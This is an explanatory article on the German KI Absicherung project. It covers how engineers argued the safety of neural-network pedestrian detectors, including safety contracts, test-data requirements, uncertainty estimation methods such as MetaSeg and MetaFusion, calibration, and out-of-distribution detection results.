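# Uncertainty, robustness and out-of-distribution detection in the KI Absicherung project

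## The project and what it counted as safety evidence

KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance") was a German research project on the safety of neural networks in automated cars. It ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with 24 partners and a budget of 41 million euros, of which the federal economics ministry paid 19.2 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. Volkswagen led the consortium and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS coordinated the science. Other partners included BMW, Audi, Opel, Bosch, Continental, Valeo, Intel and several universities. The work centred on finding pedestrians in camera images of city traffic, and the partners wanted the industry to agree on how to argue that a network does this safely enough. They did not claim to have a complete safety proof for any specific pedestrian detector, according to *KI Absicherung* (Gimm and Schicktanz,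 2022), the German Aerospace Center's final report on its part in the project.

### The detector and its errors

A neural network gets its behaviour from a large set of numbers that an algorithm adjusts on labelled example images, rather than from a written rule for what a pedestrian looks like. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) lists the several kinds of detector that the partners built. Some draw a rectangle, or bounding box, around each person. Others perform semantic segmentation, which assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. A connected group of pixels with the same class is a segment. For each pixel or object, the network outputs softmax probabilities, one number per class, which sum to one. The largest of these can be read as the network's confidence, but confidence is only useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions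 with 80% confidence are correct. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues) points out that softmax scores are often too high.

Engineers check whether a box is right by computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the true object. IoU is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. It is zero when they do not overlap, and a detection counts as correct when its IoU is above a chosen threshold. A false positive is a reported pedestrian who does not exist, and a false negative is a real pedestrian the detector misses. False negatives are usually worse when a car has to decide whether to brake.

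Manufacturers define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and light. Input that differs from the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD). A wet street can be within the ODD and still be OOD if every training image showed a dry street. A corruption is an image disturbance that arises without an attacker, such as noise, blur, rain or glare. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the network err.

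### Why the older standard does not fit

Carmakers already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers often draw them in goal structuring notation (GSN), as diagrams that link safety goals to the strategies and evidence supporting them. ISO 26262 is the established standard behind these arguments. Engineers following it rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. The rating gives a level from A to D, which determines the development and test methods they should apply. The standard sets no failure rate for software, relying instead on properties that careful programmers can ensure, such as the absence of division by zero, and on tools that check code for these properties.

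All of this addresses malfunctions, meaning broken parts or mistakes in the design or code. A pedestrian detector can have neither and still miss a child in a dark coat, because the function it learned in training was not good enough for that image. For such reasons, *KI Absicherung*, a project page by fortiss, one of the participating research institutes, describes established assurance processes as hard to transfer to machine learning.

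ISO 21448, still a draft during most of the project, fits the problem better. It covers functions that work as built but perform inadequately, as well as foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for scenarios where the function performs poorly, reduce the risk in those they find, and try to leave fewer undiscovered. The standard also requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard, but it does not provide the number or a method for deriving a figure for one network in a car from a general goal such as "avoid hitting people".

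### An example contract and its target

In 2022 engineers from Bosch, Continental, Volkswagen and two Fraunhofer institutes published an example of how to bridge that gap. They used a safety contract, which states what a component guarantees if stated assumptions hold. The contract applies to all urban situations in which pedestrians could come within range of the sensors. It assumes that the relevant pedestrians measure between 50 and 250 cm and are 3 to 50 m away. Under these assumptions, the detector has to place each bounding box within 20 cm of the true position in every frame, detect every pedestrian who is less than 50% hidden by other objects, and attach a confidence of at least 70% to each successful classification.

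Much of the numbers' value is that readers can dispute them. At 50 km/h a car covers 50 m in 3.6 seconds, so one can ask whether that range leaves enough time to brake on a wet road. If "size" means height, the assumptions may not cover a person lying in the road, and some other part of the car would have to deal with them. The example assumes that the quality of the camera signal is known and that a downstream monitor compares detections over time and against radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance).

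No trained network will meet these guarantees every time, so the engineers added a target of a 95% remaining accuracy rate, with the residual errors spread equally across all scenarios. The equal spread matters because an average can hide the fact that a detector fails mostly at night. The metric comes from Henne and colleagues, who count a prediction as certain if its confidence exceeds a threshold, here 70%. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all samples that are certain and correct, and the remaining error rate is the share that are certain but wrong.

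Suppose two detectors each get 950 of 1,000 samples right with high confidence. The first is uncertain about the other 50, so the car can slow down or fall back on another sensor. The second is confidently wrong about all 50. Both reach 95%, so the target also needs a limit on the remaining error rate. Henne and colleagues tested the metric on image classification, where every image gets an answer and a score, but a detector that overlooks someone may output no box, and therefore no low confidence score to trigger a fallback.

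The project partners disagreed for some time about what a "guarantee" can mean for a component like this. Valeo's final report, *KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), describes safety contracts as modules in which a specialist team argues one requirement in detail, and the wider safety case uses only the result. At the end of 2020 the partners were still discussing how to state that result when the component is inherently uncertain. Valeo later tried Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns a piece of evidence an interval of probabilities instead of a single value. A wide interval means that the evidence leaves a lot of uncertainty. The inputs were expert judgements, so the method shows how much doubt there is but still relies on trusting the experts.

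### Four categories of evidence

The engineers behind the contract also sorted the evidence that could support it. They start from a causal chain in which gaps in the training data, or limits of the method, leave a weakness in the network that leads to a breach of the contract under some inputs. Evidence can come from measuring the breaches, looking for the weaknesses, or showing that something prevents the weaknesses or contains their effects.

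| Category | What it consists of | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rates | Direct estimates of performance on test data | False negative rate, IoU of bounding boxes |
| Evaluation of known weaknesses | Tests for a specific defect of trained networks | Performance under corruption or attack, calibration |
| Design-time controls | Support for the claim that a step in development improved the network | Coverage of the training data, training on disturbed images |
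| Operation-time controls | Support for the claim that a check in the running car catches errors or limits their effects | OOD detection, uncertainty estimation |

Robustness testing therefore belongs with the evaluation of weaknesses, while training a network to be more robust is a design-time control. Uncertainty estimation appears on two rows because engineers can measure offline how reliable a network's confidence is and can also use that confidence on the road to reject doubtful predictions. Meta-classification serves the second purpose by using a second, small model to classify the first network's predictions as right or wrong.

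A control used during operation needs its own evidence. For an OOD detector, the engineers ask for a test report on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar input, and an argument that the data used to build it were sufficient. Researchers often measure this separation by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect. Uncertainty estimates can also serve as OOD detectors, but only if uncertainty rises on unfamiliar input, which the engineers treat as an assumption to test.

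### Why failure rates cannot carry the argument

Measured failure rates require many samples when failures are rare, although they look like the most direct evidence of the four and might be enough for a simple function. If a detector fails on a share *p* of independent samples, the probability of seeing no failure in *N* samples is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To rule out a rate above *p* with 95% confidence, testers need this probability to be 5% or less, which requires *N* to be about 3/*p*. For a failure rate of one in a million, they need about three million independent samples without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

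A camera taking 30 frames per second records three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and are far from independent. If the camera instead takes one sample every ten metres, the car has to drive 30,000 km to collect the same number. That drive is affordable but proves rather little, because one failure per million such samples still permits a failure every 10,000 km.

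In 2022, mathematicians at the University of Wuppertal, a project partner, estimated how much labelled data a more serious target would require. Germany had 4.0 traffic deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million. On the group's most favourable assumptions, testing would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. These assumptions are that testers use one frame every ten metres and accept 95% confidence, that the car must be ten times safer than human drivers, and that perception may account for half of the tolerable risk. Labelling the frames would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The least favourable assumptions require 23,000 trillion frames. The group acknowledges that it chose several of these factors ad hoc, but even if the car only had to match human drivers, the most favourable case would still require 150 billion frames.

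Engineers in other fields would use redundancy. With two networks detecting pedestrians, the system fails only if both miss the same one. If their errors are independent and each fails with probability *p*, both fail together with probability *p*², so testers can prove a failure probability of one in a trillion for the pair by proving one in a million for each. In the favourable case, this cuts the number of frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, and a third network cuts it to about 1.5 million.

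But if the errors have a correlation *ρ*, the joint failure probability becomes roughly *ρp* + *p*². For small *p*, the first term dominates unless *ρ* is about as small as *p*. A correlation of 0.01 reduces the required test data by at most a factor of 100, which leaves at least 15 billion frames. The group calculates that establishing the low correlation beforehand takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

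The Wuppertal group then measured how strongly errors were correlated between small networks that classified handwritten letters and everyday objects. Two networks with the same training data had error correlations of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the objects. Separate training data lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the architecture or starting values made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, the formula gives a saving of less than a factor of two. The group also penalised networks during training for making the same mistakes. This lowered the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Showing five networks the same digit from different angles worked better, with a mean correlation of about 0.25, but this is still far above what the calculation requires.

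These are toy problems, and the group calls its results preliminary. The letter networks were wrong on roughly one image in ten, so their correlations may be a poor guide to networks that almost never fail, and five views of a digit are more alike than a camera and a radar. Berk et al. (2017) were more hopeful about several sensors that decide by majority vote, concluding that it is feasible to test their reliability empirically if their errors depend only weakly on one another. The Wuppertal experiments are compatible with that result, but they cast doubt on whether one can assume weak dependence. Until someone demonstrates it for real sensors, a safety case cannot rest on redundancy plus a modest test drive.

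### The evidence workstream

Much of the safety evidence therefore has to come from the other three categories. The partners developed and evaluated about 80 candidate mechanisms for these categories, by Hüger's count. However, a method that improves benchmark results is not yet evidence for a safety case, and the specialists in machine learning and in safety had mostly worked separately. In 2020 the partners held "evidence workshops", each on a single method. Nagel reports that in 2021 they moved to evidence workstreams, which compared how several methods address a shared concern, such as the brittleness of networks under image disturbances.

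Four roles share the work. A method developer builds the measure that is supposed to reduce a weakness, a data engineer manages the dataset and analyses what it covers, a test engineer specifies the tests, and a safety engineer (the "safety buddy" in project language) judges whether the results hold up as evidence. They proceed as follows:

1. Method developers and safety engineers keep a catalogue of possible measures and rank them for each weakness.
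2. The test engineer designs tests of whether the chosen measures work. The method developer and the safety engineer agree on metrics that reflect safety, and the data engineer checks whether the dataset can support a statistically significant result.
3. The method developer implements the measures and runs the tests, and the team compares the outcomes.
4. If a measure is effective enough, the team adds it to the system and the safety engineer enters the test results in the safety case.
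5. If it is not, the team either combines and tunes measures and evaluates them again, or picks new ones from the catalogue and returns to test design.

Where weaknesses remain after that, the team can go back to the safety requirements or the system architecture, for instance to add a component.

Fixing the test and the metric before the comparison helps prevent a team from picking whichever number makes its method look best. The protection is partial because the person who built the measure also runs the test, so much depends on how independent the test engineer and the safety engineer are. Repeating the loop also makes it more likely that a useless measure will pass by luck. If a team tries twenty useless measures on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing, it should expect one to pass. A safety engineer who enters a result in the safety case therefore needs to know how many attempts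 came before it and whether the last one was tested on fresh data.

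## Estimating when the network is wrong

A network's own confidence is an obvious but limited guide to whether its prediction is wrong. It is often too high, and in semantic segmentation it is given for each pixel, whereas a car has to respond to whole objects such as people. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling et al., 2018) describes a way to combine the pixel values into a rating for each segment. The method, later called MetaSeg, came mainly from the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, a year before the project began. Volkswagen funded part of the work.

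### How MetaSeg rates a segment

MetaSeg uses the output of a finished segmentation network and does not change the network itself. It starts with two dispersion measures, which express how widely the softmax probabilities of a pixel are spread over the *q* classes. One is entropy, divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1:

*E* = −(1 / log *q*) · Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The other uses the probability margin, the gap between the most probable class (*p*₁) and the runner-up (*p*₂):

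*D* = 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Normalised entropy and *D* are both 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. Take a pixel with probabilities of 0.5 for road, 0.3 for person and 0.2 for car. Its normalised entropy is 1.03 / 1.10, or about 0.94, and *D* is 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the values are about 0.21 and 0.08.

The two measures differ most when the probability is split between only two classes. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images from German cities, has 19 classes. If a pixel has a probability of 0.5 for person and 0.5 for road, *D* is 1 but the entropy is only 0.24. This may partly explain why *D* was the better guide to segment quality.

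MetaSeg then averages both measures over each segment, and separately over its interior and its boundary. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the same segment. The separation matters because dispersion is usually high along the edges, even in a correct segment. The method also records the segment's size and the ratio of its area to its boundary, which is low for frayed shapes. This gives 15 numbers per segment, and MetaSeg adds the average probability of each class.

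Two simple models turn these numbers into a rating. A logistic regression estimates the probability that the segment overlaps a real object of the predicted class at all:

P(IoU > 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·*x*))

Here *x* is the list of measures and *w* is a list of weights fitted on segments with known ground truth. A linear regression estimates the IoU itself as a weighted sum of the same measures. Rottmann and colleagues adjusted the IoU slightly for this. If a traffic light splits a tree into two predicted segments, each piece would get a low IoU even though the prediction is fine, so when scoring one piece, they ignore the part of the tree that the other covers. After fitting, both models work without labels and add little computation.

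### What the Cityscapes test found

Rottmann and colleagues tested the method on 500 Cityscapes images with a strong and a weak version of the same segmentation network. They fitted the models on half of the segments, tested them on the other half, and averaged over ten random splits.

| | Stronger network | Weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all measures | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| AUROC, entropy alone | 77.9% | 76.7% |
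| Accuracy, all measures | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy, entropy alone | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy, always giving the commoner answer | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| False segments detected | 6,851 of 11,331 | 14,976 of 17,671 |

AUROC is about ten points higher than with entropy on both networks, and most of the gain comes from three inputs: the average *D* in the interior, the average *D* on the boundary, and the predicted class. The AUROC of 91.55% in the paper's abstract comes from a second test on brain scans.

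The accuracy figures are less encouraging. On the stronger network's segments, MetaSeg was seven percentage points more accurate than a program that always answered "correct", which would have been right 74.9% of the time. At the default threshold, it accepted 4,480 false segments, or 40% of all false segments. Its accuracy implies that it also rejected about 3,700 segments that did overlap a real object. Engineers can move the threshold to catch more false segments, but they will then reject more correct ones.

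The test is also lenient, because a "person" segment that covers one shoe and some pavement counts as correct. The IoU estimate is more informative. On the stronger network, it explained 75% of the variation between segments, against 49% for entropy alone, with a typical error of 0.18. This is enough to separate good segments from bad ones, but a segment with an estimated IoU of 0.5 could easily have a true value of 0.3 or 0.7. All these results pool every class, so they do not show how well the method works for pedestrians.

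Segments that flicker from one video frame to the next are another sign that the network may be wrong. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) reports an extension of the single-frame method that tracks each segment over up to ten earlier frames and adds its history to the inputs. On street videos from Karlsruhe, it reached an AUROC of 88.7%, about five points above the single-frame method with linear models. Some of that gain came from replacing the regression with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Only 142 frames had human labels. The grant acknowledged in the paper is probably the project's, since its number differs by one extra digit from the one in Wuppertal's final report, *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, 2022).

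### Pedestrians the network missed

MetaSeg can only rate segments that the network has predicted. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no person segment to rate, and the surrounding road segment counts as correct because it overlaps real road. The pedestrian's pixels may well have high entropy, but they hardly change the segment's average entropy, which is taken over hundreds of thousands of road pixels.

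The usual decision rule contributes to such misses. It gives each pixel its most probable class, which minimises the expected number of wrong pixels and treats every confusion as equally bad. Cityscapes has about 25 times as many road pixels as person pixels, so uncertain pixels tend to be labelled as road. *MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) favours rare classes by dividing each class's probability by its frequency at that position in the training images and choosing the class with the highest result. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.7 for road and 0.1 for person, and 40% of training images show road at that position while 1% show a person. The results are 1.75 for road and 10 for person, so the pixel is labelled as person.

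This finds more people but raises many false alarms. MetaFusion therefore picks out the person segments that appear only under the new rule and touch none that the standard rule found. A meta-classifier of the MetaSeg type decides which of them to keep, and the rest of the image stays as it was under the standard rule. A mistake by this filter can lose a newly found person, but never one whom the standard rule had already found. Chan and colleagues counted the errors on the Cityscapes validation images, grouping pedestrians and riders together as "human":

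| | Missed, stronger network | False alarms, stronger network | Missed, weaker network | False alarms, weaker network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 679 | 774 | 839 | 865 |
| Lowered bar | 421 | 3,003 | 476 | 4,885 |
| MetaFusion | 508 | 1,272 | 553 | 1,606 |

On the weaker network, lowering the detection threshold alone produced 11 extra false alarms for each person segment it recovered. MetaFusion reduced this to 2.6 while keeping 79% of the recovered segments. That still leaves 741 extra false alarms in 500 images, about 1.5 per image, and a car could not brake for every one. Tracking or radar might remove some of them.

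MetaFusion still left two thirds of the original misses on the weaker network and three quarters on the stronger one. Chan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the stronger network to its higher confidence, which leaves fewer places where the two rules disagree. Even without any filter, the lowered bar missed 421 of the 679. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but a better network may well give less warning of the people it still misses, so the results from these 2018 networks need to be repeated on newer ones.

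The filter's most useful input, by a large margin, was how much of a segment's edge borders pixels labelled as bicycle. This makes sense, since a "person" next to a bicycle is probably a real rider. The filter may therefore be better at confirming riders than people on foot, but the combined "human" class hides any such difference. A safety case for pedestrian detection would need separate figures for people on foot.

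In principle, engineers could assign a penalty to each kind of confusion and choose the class with the lowest expected penalty, but they would then have to state how many false alarms one missed person is worth. Rottmann and colleagues point to the ethical problems of naming such numbers and propose class frequency as a "natural" alternative. But frequency does not measure harm. Walls, fences and poles are about as rare in Cityscapes as pedestrians, and Chan and colleagues had to merge the classes into eight broad categories to keep the rule from favouring these objects. The choice of categories therefore sets the penalties indirectly, and a safety engineer should still ask for the reasons behind it.

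Another approach looks for missed people in information that the segmentation network does not use. Maag and Rottmann (2022), in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, used the single camera image to estimate the distance at every pixel and trained another network to separate road users from background on the resulting depth map. They added the road users it found to the original segmentation and again used a meta-classifier to remove false alarms. When the same share of detections was correct, this method found up to 2.7 percentage points more of the road users in Cityscapes and up to 13 points more of the relevant objects in other datasets.

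The same experiments show that the filter can make results worse. Maag and Rottmann measured the trade-off between false alarms and misses by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. In the worst case, on images from a different dataset, the combined system scored 42%, while the network alone scored 49%. Retraining only the meta-classifier on about 100 labelled images from the new dataset raised the combined system's score to 83%. A carmaker that relies on meta-classification therefore has to validate both the detector and the meta-classifier for the places where the car will drive.

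### Other measures of uncertainty

Softmax probabilities come from one run of one network, so they may not show whether another equally well-trained network would have given a different answer. Monte Carlo dropout tries to estimate this variation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and engineers can leave it on afterwards, run the same image several times, and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and the uncertainty is how much their outputs differ. It multiplies the computation needed for both training and operation by the number of networks. It also misses errors that all its members share, which is a serious weakness because the Wuppertal group found that errors were highly correlated between networks with the same training data.

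Computing time matters in a car that has to process many frames per second. Colling, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) transferred MetaSeg to lidar in *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation*. They cited as an advantage that MetaSeg needs one run of the network, while Monte Carlo dropout needs several.

In 2022 a Wuppertal group, with project funding, compared several uncertainty measures for a detector that draws bounding boxes. Such a detector proposes many overlapping boxes, keeps the one with the highest score and discards its neighbours. The group's output-based measures use the discarded boxes. If many of them lie in nearly the same place, the detection is probably real, while a lone box or widely scattered boxes make it doubtful. These measures take little computation because the detector has already produced the boxes.

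The group's gradient-based measures are less intuitive. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the true label and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the network's weights that would reduce the error. On the road there is no true label, so the group used the network's own final prediction in its place:

*g* = ∇_θ *J*(candidate boxes, predicted box)

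*J* is the training error and θ the weights. If the candidate boxes already agree with the final prediction, the weights would barely have to change and *g* is small. A large *g* indicates that the prediction is uncertain. The group summarised the gradients of the last two layers in 108 numbers per box, skipping boxes with very low scores to reduce computation.

A meta-classifier then used each set of measures to separate correct boxes (IoU above 0.5) from false ones. The table gives the results on KITTI, a set of German street scenes.

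| Measure | Extra computation | AUROC on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own score | None | 96.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30 random samples per image | 97.6% |
| Output-based | Statistics on boxes already computed | About 98% or more |
| Gradient-based | A gradient for each box | 98.0% |
| All combined | All of the above | 98.6% |

For this detector, the output-based measures, which take little compute, did better than dropout. The gap between these measures and the detector's own score was wider on two datasets of everyday photographs than on KITTI. The group did not test ensembles. Combining the measures helped, so they carry partly different information, and nine well-chosen numbers were almost as good as the full set.

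Better ratings improved detection only slightly. The group also let the meta-classifier decide which boxes to keep, including ones the detector would have dropped for their low scores. Mean average precision, a common summary of detection quality, rose from about 91% to just under 92%. The detector's plain score still gave the best balance between false alarms and misses.

### Correcting the confidence

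The methods so far mostly try to rank predictions from doubtful to safe. A score can rank predictions perfectly and still be far too high throughout, so calibration is a separate problem. Temperature scaling, the simplest remedy, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant *T* before the softmax step. Engineers choose *T* using images not used for training, and a value above 1 lowers the confidence. The most probable class stays the same, so temperature scaling corrects the confidence but does not fix wrong predictions.

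Researchers at Hochschule Ruhr West and the engineering company EFS tested related methods with project funding. They grouped detections by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct detections. For one detector on Cityscapes, a simple correction reduced the average gap from 10.8 to 3.3 percentage points when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. At a stricter threshold of 0.75, the gap fell from 29.5 to 4.4 points. The area under the precision-recall curve did not change in either case, as expected, because the correction does not change how detections are ranked.

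For pedestrians, the gap grew towards the edges of the image, where someone stepping off the pavement may first appear. Correcting every box in the same way reduced the gap, and also accounting for each box's position and size reduced it further at the edges. The second method needs more data, however, because each combination of confidence, position and size requires its own examples.

The researchers also concluded that semantic segmentation networks are well calibrated and need no correction, but that is too generous a basis for safety evidence. Their plots for the pedestrian class still showed overconfidence. Their measure averages over pixels, and most pixels in a street image do not belong to a pedestrian. The network rightly gives these a low pedestrian probability, which makes the average look good.

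### When confidence can count as evidence

The project's workstream "Unreliable Confidence Information" addressed these problems. Valeo's engineers worked out how its results could fit into the overall safety argument, using a mechanism named "Local Uncertainty Realism" as their example. According to Nagel, the confidence has to be reliable, which was the subject of the workstream, and the system has to use it safely. The second condition depends on the first and also requires engineers to trace what happens to the confidence value after it leaves the network. This tracing connects a weakness specific to neural networks with older safety analysis, in which engineers follow a fault from one component to the next.

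Good calibration is not enough to make a system safe. If a detector gives 1,000 boxes a confidence of 30% and 300 of them contain a pedestrian, those confidences are perfectly calibrated. Braking software that discards every box below the example contract's 70% threshold would discard all 300 boxes that contain a pedestrian. Software that slows the car for each of the 1,000 boxes would slow it unnecessarily 700 times. The confidence is equally reliable in both designs, but the first is plainly unsafe.

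The same reasoning applies to MetaSeg. A system that deleted every segment with a poor rating would also delete some of the 3,700 or so correct segments that MetaSeg rejected in the Cityscapes test, and some of those could be people. Using a poor rating to trigger a radar check would do much less harm. MetaFusion is easier to defend here because it filters only the additional detections.

Uncertainty can also be useful before a car is on the road, when mistakes do less harm. In mid-2020 Valeo drafted a strategy for choosing test images, which Nagel describes as still a concept at that time. Engineers would run the network on large amounts of unlabelled data, add more images of the kind that pushed its uncertainty above a threshold, and label only the images they selected. This method would not select images on which the network is confidently wrong, so a test set built only this way would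 leave out some of the most dangerous errors.

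## Detecting scenes and objects outside the training data

Uncertainty measures depend on what a network learned from its training images, so they may fail when the camera delivers something else. Engineers need to separate three questions here. Has the car left its ODD? Does the whole image differ from the training data? Does a familiar scene contain an unknown object? Suppose a carmaker approves a driving function for one city, by day and in any weather, but trains the network only on clear days there:

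| Situation | Outside the ODD? | Unfamiliar image? | Unknown object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car crosses the city limit into a similar street | Yes | No | No |
| The first fog of autumn arrives | No | Yes | No |
| A sofa lies in the road on a clear day | No | No | Yes |

According to Nagel, Valeo's engineers defined a network's ODD as the distribution of its training data, which merges the first two questions. Under this definition, the car in the fog would be outside its ODD because the carmaker lacked training images of fog, even though it had promised that the car would handle fog.

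In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, Burton and colleagues (2022), who developed the example contract, list three ways to notice that a car is leaving its ODD. The car can compare its position with a map, measure a condition directly, for example with a rain sensor, or run an OOD detector on its camera images. A map works better for detecting the city limit because the images look the same on both sides. The other two situations need a detector that examines the image.

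### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

Valeo built a detector for whole images on top of DeepLabV3+, a common segmentation network in which an encoder compresses the image and a decoder assigns a class to each pixel. The engineers added a second decoder that rebuilds the original image from the compressed version, which contains a third as many numbers as the original. They kept the segmentation network's weights fixed while training the new decoder, so the segmentation did not change. They expected the second decoder to rebuild well only scenes similar to its training images, so that a poor reconstruction would indicate an unfamiliar scene.

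They measured the quality of the reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images, and MAX is the largest possible pixel value. The typical error is 10% of the brightness range at 20 dB and 20% at 14 dB.

The project's own images varied too little in weather and light for this test, so Valeo used Synthia, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The engineers trained the decoder on 2,392 dawn images. They tested it on 1,775 dawn images from other sequences and on 13,921 images in other conditions, including night, fog, rain and winter. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 dB, and most of the others between 13 and 20 dB, so a single image scoring between 18 and 20 dB could belong to either group. Averaging the scores over consecutive images narrowed both ranges,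 and with 50 images the groups no longer overlapped.

Collecting 50 images at five per second takes 10 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 139 m in that time, nearly three times the 50 m upper limit of the example contract's range. This delay is too long for detecting sudden changes, such as glare at the end of a tunnel, but may be short enough for nightfall or thickening fog. Nagel expects a higher frame rate to shorten the wait, but it may help less than hoped because images taken closer together are more alike, so averaging them removes less of the variation. Engineers could also use the detector to find unfamiliar scenes in recorded drives.

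The complete separation also rests on little data. The 1,775 dawn images make only 35 separate groups of 50. Even if these groups were independent, the absence of false alarms would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm rate as high as 8%, or one every two minutes. The test also shows only that the detector can tell dawn from other conditions, since a summer image counted as unfamiliar even if the network segmented it well.

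Valeo also tested a variational autoencoder from Bosch, a separate network that compresses an image into a probability distribution and rebuilds the image from it. The project had drawn up a trial safety argument in GSN that relied on the autoencoder to recognise OOD images during driving, but nobody had yet shown that it could.

Valeo's engineers trained the autoencoder on the Synthia dawn images and compared these with images of winter nights, rain and autumn. They tried two measures of reconstruction error, one measure of the compressed distribution, and several distances between an image's compressed form and its nearest neighbours. None of these separated the groups. They then trained a segmentation network on the same dawn images and looked through about 50 further examples for a link between poor reconstruction and poor segmentation, but found none. Nagel concludes that the test could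 not confirm that the autoencoder works for its intended use.

The comparison between the two detectors was not quite even, since Valeo reports averaging over sequences only for its own detector, which also failed to separate single images. The negative result was still useful because it showed that the trial argument relied on a check with no demonstrated effect. Testing mechanisms individually took so much effort that by mid-2021 Valeo wanted to compare them on shared benchmarks.

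### Training for high entropy on unknown objects

There is also a mathematical problem with treating rare data as anomalous. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, point out that rarity depends on how one describes the data. If *z*′ is another description of the same data *z*, the two probability densities are related by

*p*(*z*′) = *p*(*z*) · |det(∂*z*/∂*z*′)|

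The last factor can make an outlier look ordinary. In one dimension, for example, replacing every value with its percentile makes all values equally common. The ratio of the density of normal data to that of anomalies avoids this problem because the same factor appears in both densities and cancels. But engineers need examples of what anomalies might look like to use this ratio.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, took their examples from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They removed all images that contained Cityscapes classes, such as people and cars, which left 46,751. They then trained an existing segmentation network for four more rounds, each time mixing 297 random COCO images into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The training minimised a weighted sum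 of two errors:

*L* = (1 − *λ*) · [−log *p*ᵧ] + *λ* · [−(1/*q*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ]

The first error applies to Cityscapes pixels and is small when the true class *y* has a high probability. The second applies to COCO pixels and is smallest when all *q* classes have the same probability, which is also when entropy is highest. Chan and his co-authors set *λ* to 0.9.

After this training, the method marks every pixel whose normalised entropy exceeds a threshold and joins neighbouring marked pixels into candidate objects. A meta-classifier then removes likely false alarms. The test used LostAndFound, 1,203 German street images with obstacles on the road. The table shows each version at the threshold with the highest F1 score, excluding thresholds so low that they harmed ordinary segmentation. False alarms and missed objects both lower F1.

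| Version | Threshold | False alarms | Missed objects | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Original network with filter | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retrained network | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Retrained network with filter | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The drop from 1,242 errors to 598 emphasised in the paper comes mostly from combining a lower threshold with the filter, which also works on the original network. With the filter in place, retraining reduces false alarms from 412 to 290 but barely changes the number of misses. Retraining has a larger effect without the filter, and it lowered the mean IoU on Cityscapes only from 90% to 89%.

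At a threshold of 0.3, the filter removed nearly 7,800 of the retrained network's false alarms but also 117 objects that the network had found. The scoring was lenient, because a candidate counted as correct if it touched an object by a single pixel. Chan and colleagues fitted and tested the filter on segments from the same dataset, and Maag and Rottmann's results on other datasets suggest that such a filter may need refitting elsewhere.

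### Whether uncertainty rises on unknown objects

*SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a public benchmark partly funded by the project, is a good test of the assumption that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar input. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), who created it, wanted more variety than the nine types of object in LostAndFound. They also objected that LostAndFound treats children as unknown although Cityscapes contains them.

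The benchmark has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 images with objects, such as animals, that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes and can appear anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 images and covers anything lying on the road, known or unknown. Competitors submit predictions without seeing the labels.

The pixel score in the table is average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 14% on the anomaly track and 0.3% on the obstacle track. The object score is F1 averaged over several overlap thresholds, and it gives small objects the same weight as large ones.

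| Method in 2021 | Anomaly, pixels | Anomaly, objects | Obstacle, pixels | Obstacle, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 28.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
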